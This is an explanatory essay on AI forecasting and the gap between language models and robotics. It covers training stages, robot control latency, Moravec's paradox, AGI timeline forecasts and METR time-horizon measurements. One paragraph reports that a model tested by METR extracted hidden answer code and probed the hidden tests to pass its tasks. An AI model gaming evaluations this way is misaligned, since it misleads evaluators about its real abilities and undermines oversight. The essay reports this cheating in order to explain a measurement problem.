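# Whether AI expectations run ahead of capability, and how long the step from language models to embodied intelligence may take

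## Language models, robots and what it means for expectations to run ahead

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The report also lists housework among the things that AI cannot yet do through a robot. Housework requires what researchers call embodied intelligence, the ability to perceive and act in the physical world through a body.

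Whether people expect too much of AI depends on which technology they mean, language models or robots, and on what they think a success proves.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Developers set these weights mostly through pre-training. They gather text from across the internet, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the network, which gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or chemistry by hand, but the network learns a good deal of chemistry because doing so helps it predict the next line of a chemistry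 textbook.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Developers make the model usable by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, or radiology images for a hospital model.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the training program adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. For maths and code, a program can check the answer or run the software. Because the model is no longer copying examples, it can find methods that nobody demonstrated. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computing each time someone uses the model but helps on hard problems.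 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. The larger model has 32 billion weights. The team trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main pre-training run, then on extra maths, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents so that it could handle long inputs. These stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more. The team puts the cost of computing at $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the training method.

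### What a robot's controller has to do

A robot's controller runs in a loop, reading the cameras and joint sensors, working out a command for every motor and sending the commands. Many recent robots do this with a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that researchers have retrained to output movements. The network may therefore closely resemble a chatbot's, even though its job is quite different.

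One reason is that a robot has to respond in time, for example to catch a cup before it tips over, whereas a slow chatbot is merely annoying. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give figures for π0, a robot model with 3 billion weights from Physical Intelligence, where all three work. Its target is 50 commands a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each, but the first part of the calculation alone takes 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card. A model with 7 billion weights needed 321 milliseconds even after engineers had tuned it for speed, long enough for sixteen commands to fall due at the same rate. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls finishing the calculation between two commands "practically unattainable".

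Engineers get round this by having the model compute movements in short bursts. If a burst is too long, the robot acts on an old picture of the scene. Shorter bursts make it switch plans more often, and successive plans may conflict. For example, if one plan takes the arm over an obstacle and the next takes it under, switching halfway jerks the arm. Black and colleagues propose having the model compute the next burst while the robot carries out the current one. The software fixes the movements that the robot will have made by the time the next burst is ready, and fits the rest to them. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a set-up in which the robot stops and waits only if the next burst comes too late.

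Contact is harder still, because an ordinary egg and a steel egg can look the same to a camera but need very different handling. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that roboticists have known for more than 40 years how to make an arm write on a whiteboard without crushing the marker. They program the arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. This works when the engineers know a lot in advance about the arm, the board and the task. Robots that learn from video and human demonstrations mostly learn positions instead, and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told the magazine that such data lack many of the signals needed to control force.

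Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Brooks argued that training on hand movements without touch and force will not produce human dexterity. Kuindersma himself thinks robots can do some useful tasks without force control, and moving slowly makes the problem much smaller. Russ Tedrake of MIT points out that current hardware is very capable when a person operates it remotely, which would suggest that the control software is the limitation. But a remote operator has a lifetime of experience handling objects, and it is hard to say how much of that a robot could learn from pictures.

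A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than a coding agent's. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and go back to yesterday's version. A robot can pick up a dropped sock, but it can't repair a dropped egg. Software agents can also do permanent damage, by deleting a file or sending a payment, but those are separate actions, so a developer can add a check before each one. A robot arm moves continuously, so there is no obvious point at which to add one.

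### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between clever programs and clumsy robots is older than language models. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known statement of this in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

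Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose programs already reasoned about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs, however, took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people are not very good at it and machines can match them more easily.

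Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives a current example: language models can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. The company accepts the evolutionary explanation and adds a more practical one, that people do not post instructions on the web for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone can do it and nobody could put it into words. On this view, the paradox is largely due to missing data and should fade as companies collect recordings of physical work. Physical Intelligence sells this approach, so it has an interest in the diagnosis, but anyone could see that the diagnosis was wrong if companies collected many more recordings and the robots did not get better.

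*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, disputes the paradox and argues that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Researchers don't find these tasks interesting, so they talk about the others, which naturally seem to fit the paradox. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012. He thinks what matters is whether a task is closed, like chess, with fixed rules and instant feedback, or open, like law, where no program can grade a million arguments. This distinction fits reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score attempts.

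I think this objection works against Moravec's paradox as a law of nature, but it is much weaker against the narrower observation that robots have trailed behind programs for half a century. Even that observation doesn't show when robots will catch up. Moravec believed in the paradox and still expected robots of roughly 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals.

### Once, reliably, widely, and in the economy

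Suppose a company posts a video of a robot opening a door. If nobody was steering the robot remotely, the video shows that it opened that door once, which is enough to refute anyone who had called the feat impossible. But viewers can't tell from the video how many earlier attempts failed.

Showing that a robot can open doors reliably, rather than just once, requires counting its failures across a range of doors. When Quanta asked whether two of the best-known humanoids could manage any doorway or staircase, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes one of them, answered "Not reliably." They could probably manage a particular door. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, reports that industry executives call even backflips a misleading sign of progress, and that they are close to figuring out door handles but haven't yet.

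The reliability a robot needs depends on its job. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) require over 99% for picking items in a warehouse, but think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability would open a large consumer market. Their scale for robot tasks starts with demonstrating parts of a task in a laboratory, then moves to laboratory validation, pilot projects and production use. They also warn against assuming that a skill carries over to new objects or places unless someone has shown that it does.

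A third claim is that a technology is widely used, which can happen before it is reliable. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it still produces false statements. Users can ignore a bad paragraph, but a robot that loses its grip on a saucepan could injure someone, so robots will probably have to be dependable before they become common.

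Saying that a technology will change the economy is a further claim, and that change usually comes later. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Narayanan uses this case to argue that even breakthroughs spread slowly, because the supporting infrastructure is not there yet. Brooks has made a set of predictions with specific dates, based on delays of this kind.

Someone can therefore underestimate a technology while overestimating its effects. A person would have made both mistakes by saying in 2020 that no language model would ever solve olympiad problems, and that if one did, office work would vanish within a year.

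### A hundred steps at 99%

Most useful work takes many steps, and small failure rates add up. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it finishes n of them with probability pⁿ. For a 100-step task at 99% per step:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step succeeds independently and a single error fails the task, a system that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The longest task it can finish at least half the time is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Because cutting the error rate tenfold makes this task about ten times longer, a small improvement per step can look like a sudden leap in what a system can do. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the 69 steps to 22.

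This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that one failure ruins the task, and that failures are independent of each other. None of these assumptions holds in real work. If the system detects half of its failures and can retry each one once, with the same 99% chance of success, the result rises from 37% to about 60%. If it detects nine in ten, the result reaches about 90%, even though the system is no better at the steps themselves. A programming agent with a good set of tests can recover from failures in roughly this way. A robot can also try again after dropping a sock, but not after breaking a glass.

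Dependence between steps can also make things worse. A hand that ends up slightly out of place starts its next movement from a position the training examples may never have covered, so it drifts further. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a system learns continuous movements by imitation, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even where the physics is stable. Demonstrations that cover a good range of situations can prevent this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that the problem is milder with separate choices, such as moves in a board game. If the failures all come from one kind of door handle, most tasks go better than the calculation predicts, but tasks with that handle fail every time, even when retried.

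### What would count as general AI

General AI, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most things people can do. Nobody has settled which things, compared with which people, or how dependably. (The similar term "general-purpose AI" asks for much less. It covers any system that handles a variety of tasks, and so includes today's chatbots.)

One of the bigger differences between definitions of general AI is whether it needs a body. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Taken literally, this includes plumbing, so a system that works only at a keyboard would not qualify, however clever it is. Anyone who cares about general AI because of the jobs it might take over has good reason to include physical work. Other definitions cover only mental work, or work that a person could do remotely on a computer.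 This is reasonable too, because a physicist who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent for being unable to fold laundry.

Some people want machines to have bodies for a different reason. They think a machine needs a body to understand anything. Brooks finds this idea in a 1948 paper by Alan Turing. Turing thought the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside finding things out, though he judged this too hard for the technology of the time. Many later researchers also expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use words well. Brooks, who is no enthusiast, admits that language models became fluent without such experience. This is strong evidence against the idea that language requires a body, but it doesn't show that a system could learn physical skills from text, such as how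 hard to turn a stiff tap.

People also change their minds about what counts as intelligence. Chess and speech recognition once seemed to require it, but after machines mastered them, many people decided they were just computation. Sceptics can keep raising the standard indefinitely, and enthusiasts can choose a definition that an existing product already meets. A predicted date for general AI therefore means little until the forecaster has said what the machine must be able to do, including whether it must perform physical tasks.

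## When forecasters expect general AI, with and without a robot

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, has two long-running questions about general AI. Software alone could satisfy one of them, while the other also requires the system to control a robot that builds a model car. In October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the software-only question and 8 November 2030 for the model-car question, about 38 months later.

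Those 38 months are not the crowd's estimate of how far robots will trail behind language models, partly because of the questions' detailed terms and partly because of how medians work.

### What the two questions require

The computer-only question came from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things that a single system must be able to do, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

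- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which means convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is a person.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. This tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "the vase wouldn't fit in the box because it was too tall".
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full maths section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system must read the questions from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
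- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The model-car question opened in August 2020 and sets a higher bar, since it only requires that at least some humans could pass each test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives these conditions:

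- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges do their best to unmask the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read. The system gets suitable robot hardware but must work autonomously.
- Average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields of expertise, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
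- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, where only its first answer to each problem counts.

Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject of the question set. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of February 2026, includes only the 90% average requirement, so Metaculus appears to have dropped the 75% minimum.

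Both questions require a "unified" system, so developers can't bundle together four specialised programs. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress on the car. Developers can settle either question with a confident and credible statement that their system would pass. The question's author and two AI experts can vote on doubtful cases.

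The date that counts is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the verdict comes later. This may explain why the October forecasts for the computer-only question put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

Building the car is a real test of manipulation, but a single demonstration is enough, and the conditions include no time limit or limit on earlier failures. A robot that built the car once after a month of failed attempts would count, even though it would be too unreliable to use at home.

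### How the dates have moved

Metaculus forecasts for general AI moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In February 2025, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It was July 2032 by August and June 2033 by the end of October. The forecast for the computer-only question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), also moved later, but more slowly.

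| Date of forecast | Median, computer-only | Median, model car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 63 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

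The model-car date shifted back and forth only slightly for months. It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and back to February 2033 on Metaculus in June. It then moved 27 months earlier in about four months. Even so, the October 2026 forecast was seven months later than the one from February 2025.

It is hard to say what caused these swings. Metaculus lets users vote on factors that would speed up or delay general AI, but the results do not help much. In the copy on Longterm Wiki, a Chinese war with Taiwan (83 votes) and strong American regulation of AI companies (50 votes) both have the label "Earlier".

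The ranges matter more than the exact dates. In October 2026, the middle 50% of the crowd's forecast for the model car ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so the crowd gave a one in four chance that it would take more than ten years. A newspaper that reports only "November 2030" omits this range and may have to report a quite different date a few months later.

### Why 38 months is not the robot lag

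The two questions differ in much more than the car. A system that can build the car could still fail because a judge recognizes it as an AI in the second hour of conversation, or because it solves only 85% of the programming problems. Part of the 38 months is therefore due to conditions that have nothing to do with robots, and nobody has asked the forecasters how much.

Other details may push the computer-only date later and so make the difference look smaller than it should. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably had more than ten SAT exams in its training data, and a company has little commercial reason to train one on filtered data, or to spend days on *Montezuma's Revenge*, just to meet a forecasting website's criteria. A system could therefore be capable enough for years before anyone claimed that it met the question's exact terms.

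Even if the robot were the only difference, subtracting one median from the other would not give the median lag. Suppose three people forecast the year of a general AI without a robot and the year of one with a robot:

| Forecaster | Without a robot | With a robot | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2040 | 13 years |
| B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2036 | 1 year |

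The medians in the two date columns are six years apart, but two of the three forecasters expect a lag of one year. The median date is B's in the column without a robot and C's in the column with one, so the six-year gap compares two different people's forecasts.

Subtracting the medians can also understate the lag. If the three pairs were (2027, 2037), (2037, 2037) and (2038, 2048), both medians would be 2037. The difference would be zero, though two of the three people expect a lag of ten years.

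Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average dates are five years apart and the average lag is also five years. But a few very late forecasts can make an average much later, and the crowd's forecasts include many of them. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the model-car question had 1.4% of its probability after 2199.

Metaculus asks forecasters directly for the lag between weakly general AI and a different milestone, the first superintelligent AI. The median in October 2026 was 28 months, with a middle range from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030. Taken at face value, that puts superintelligence ten months before the median date for a general AI that can assemble a model car.

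Some forecasters may believe that. But only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the one about the model car. Adding medians is also no more reliable than subtracting them.

A system can't meet all four conditions before it meets the model-car condition, so the median date for all four can't be earlier than the median for the model car alone. If the crowd's forecasts are consistent, it therefore thinks AI will more likely than not be able to direct a robot through a fiddly assembly job by November 2030.

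### Forecasts about robots alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has since helped to write questions that leave out the Turing tests. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, announced the series with Metaculus in April 2026. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists the estimates for October 2026:

| What robots must do on their own | Median | Forecasters |
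|---|---|---|
| Build IKEA furniture (commercially available robots) | 21 November 2029 | 32 |
| Build a personal computer (commercially available robots) | 12 February 2030 | 23 |
| Build a small house (general-purpose robots) | August 2032 | 16 |

The furniture and computer tasks are harder than the model car in one respect, because the robot must be on sale, whereas a laboratory could use a prototype to build the car. Yet the median date for the furniture is about a year earlier than for the model car. The car may be more delicate work, but the other conditions in the general AI question probably also account for some of its later date.

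These medians come from so few forecasters, though, that a handful of people can move them. In June 2026, Metaculus' question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had 19 forecasters and a median of 13 August 2030, six months later than its October median.

Forecasts on the site's older questions vary widely by task. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) covers a robot that can reliably and safely change a baby's nappy unassisted. In October 2025 the median was July 2041. Forecasters on a related question expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, nearly nine years earlier, with a middle range from 2029 to 2038. For a machine as good as a kindergartner at building with LEGO, the median was March 2027.

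These dates span more than fourteen years, though all are for manual tasks. Handling a baby is hard for a robot because the baby wriggles and there is little room for mistakes. Any single figure for how far robots lag behind language models therefore depends on the chore chosen.

Forecasters are more confident that people will be able to buy a robot than they are about what it will do. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. A robot that can learn a task from video may still not do it reliably, so robots could reach this price well before they are reliable in the home.

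### Experts who expect it in 2050

A panel of specialists gives much later dates than the Metaculus crowd for a general AI with no body. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026.

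The institute defined general AI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

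The 2050 date assumes that general AI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. On the experts' curve, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because the institute took the two medians separately, but it would widen the disagreement with Metaculus by about seven years.

A further complication is that the question asks people to predict what the panel will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute has mishandled a question about the panel's views before. After it published *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, the blogger titotal pointed out the error, and the institute revised its report.

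On average, these experts think it about 70% likely that by 2040, ten years before their median date for general AI, AI will be at least as important as electricity. That total combines a 35% chance that it will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. This is compatible with a late date for general AI because a technology can transform a great many jobs without beating the best people in all of them.

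### Forecasters who expect automated programming first

The AI Futures Project is at the other end. This small group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its forecasters focus on a milestone they call the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

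AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shows how the group gets its dates. The simplest version starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If they work twice as fast with AI, the speed-up is 2, and the gain over working without AI is 2 − 1 = 1. The method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives:

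5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. If today's speed-up is only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the same calculation gives 44 months, or spring 2030. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic staff suggest, the automated coder arrives in late 2027.

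The group's full model can also start from companies' revenue or from time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate). Kokotajlo found that all three starting points led to nearly the same date, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the values for all three himself. The group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing values.

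Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought his version of the model was overconfident, so he lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The group did not make this clear until August, and its members had been making different assumptions before then. Readers who expect new laws or long pauses would therefore expect later dates.

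Automating the work of programmers is also far from automating everything. The group uses "AGI" only for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and even that definition doesn't cover physical tasks such as fixing a tap.

### How a definition can move the date by decades

These groups differ in both who answered and what they forecast, so comparing them can't show how much the definition matters. A 2023 survey of AI researchers comes closer because it asked members of the same profession about two definitions. Assuming that science continued without disruption, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2116.

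Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Yet the researchers' dates for these two descriptions are 69 years apart, perhaps because "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and nannies, while "task" makes them think of something on a screen. A forecast that can move this much with the wording is weak evidence about the technology. The dates also shifted a good deal from the year before, when they were 2060 and 2164.

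| Who | What AI must do | Condition | Median | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | Pass four tests on a computer | None | September 2027 | No |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo in April | Be worth more to an AI company than all its software engineers | Development as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 | No |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | Pass four harder tests | None | November 2030 | One assembly job |
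| AI researchers in 2023 | Outperform humans at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | General AI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | No |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Be able to automate every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 | Yes |

Physical work explains little of this spread, since the institute's experts exclude it and still give a later date than the researchers, who include it. The word "every" probably explains more, because probabilities multiply across occupations as they do across the steps of a long task. If AI had an independent 90% chance of mastering each of 20 occupations by some date, it would have only a 12% chance of mastering them all. The true figure would be higher, because an advance that helps with accounting will often help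 with tax law. But the date for "every occupation" is still the date for the last one AI masters, so a forecaster who expects even one job to remain beyond AI until 2070 has to give that date or a later one.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The specialists' later dates deserve less trust because their earlier forecasts were too cautious about language models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

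One surprise doesn't prove much, since events with an 8.6% chance do happen. But in its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes. Most of the progress that the experts had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

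Experts have also been too early in predicting AI milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the milestones in an older survey of AI experts, and warns that judging when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective. The experts' median forecast for sorting previously unknown objects into classes was mid-2020, and the grader dated the achievement to 2021. Their median forecast for providing telephone banking as well as a human was 2022, but AI had not done so when the milestones were graded.

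The AI Futures Project has predicted faster progress than has occurred. In August 2026, it estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is fairly close for such a dramatic scenario, but the group chose which predictions to grade and how to combine them. It says its largest numerical miss was the public's attention to AI. *AI 2027* also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks it would have heard by now if that had happened.

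In January 2026, a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions for the year, half of which she thought 80% likely and half 20%. When she scored them in August, with help from two AI models, AI had progressed fastest in mathematics, where it was well ahead of schedule. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. An AI had also finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

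AI had progressed more slowly at arranging things in the real world. She had thought it 80% likely that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the piñata, but in August she couldn't tell whether any AI had done so. A wedding for 100, which she had thought 20% likely, was still far off. She judged that overall AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. None of the ten tasks required a robot, so progress on them gives little reason to bring forward the dates for the furniture, the model car or the nappy.

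## Coding assistants, measured ability and finished software

Programming suits language models better than almost any other work, because they have a vast amount of code to learn from and a computer can check their output. If the models fall short of expectations even in programming, they will probably fall further short in fields without those advantages.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures programming ability by a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. Their average time on a task, counting only successful attempts,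 sets the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The early Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, more than five times as long.

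If a model had the same small chance of error at every step, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The real difference is larger because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for a model. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails, so an 80% success rate requires much shorter tasks.

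Employers would often want a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours. Nor can the model necessarily do two days of an employee's work, because METR's testers are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project would need less time. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading.

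### Readings at the edge of the test

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, and that of the early Mythos model at 16 hours or more in May. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

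When METR added Mythos, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. METR can locate the 50% point on the curve only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. Once the model passes most of them, a few results can move the estimate by many hours. METR had already enlarged the task set in January, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026).

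Cheating caused another problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

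*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR published in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

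Models also look less capable on other tests than the horizons suggest. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* lists scores of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, which assesses whether code is ready to merge into a project. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on hard work in eleven fields, including software engineering, and the best model scored 12%.

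The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At 80% success, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The companies collected these data themselves, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. But real work includes unclear goals and half-remembered decisions, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks, so it would be surprising if models did equally well at both.

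### A trial that found developers slower

The best-known evidence against coding assistants, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, is now out of date. In that trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR estimated that AI cut the time taken by 18% for developers returning from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

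Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR also thinks the experiment missed many of the developers and tasks that gain most from AI, so the true speed-up could be much larger. It believes AI probably did make these developers faster by late 2025. Some developers report very large speed-ups, but METR found in its first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

### A company that set out to double its output

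*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers consider their results an upper bound for the industry.

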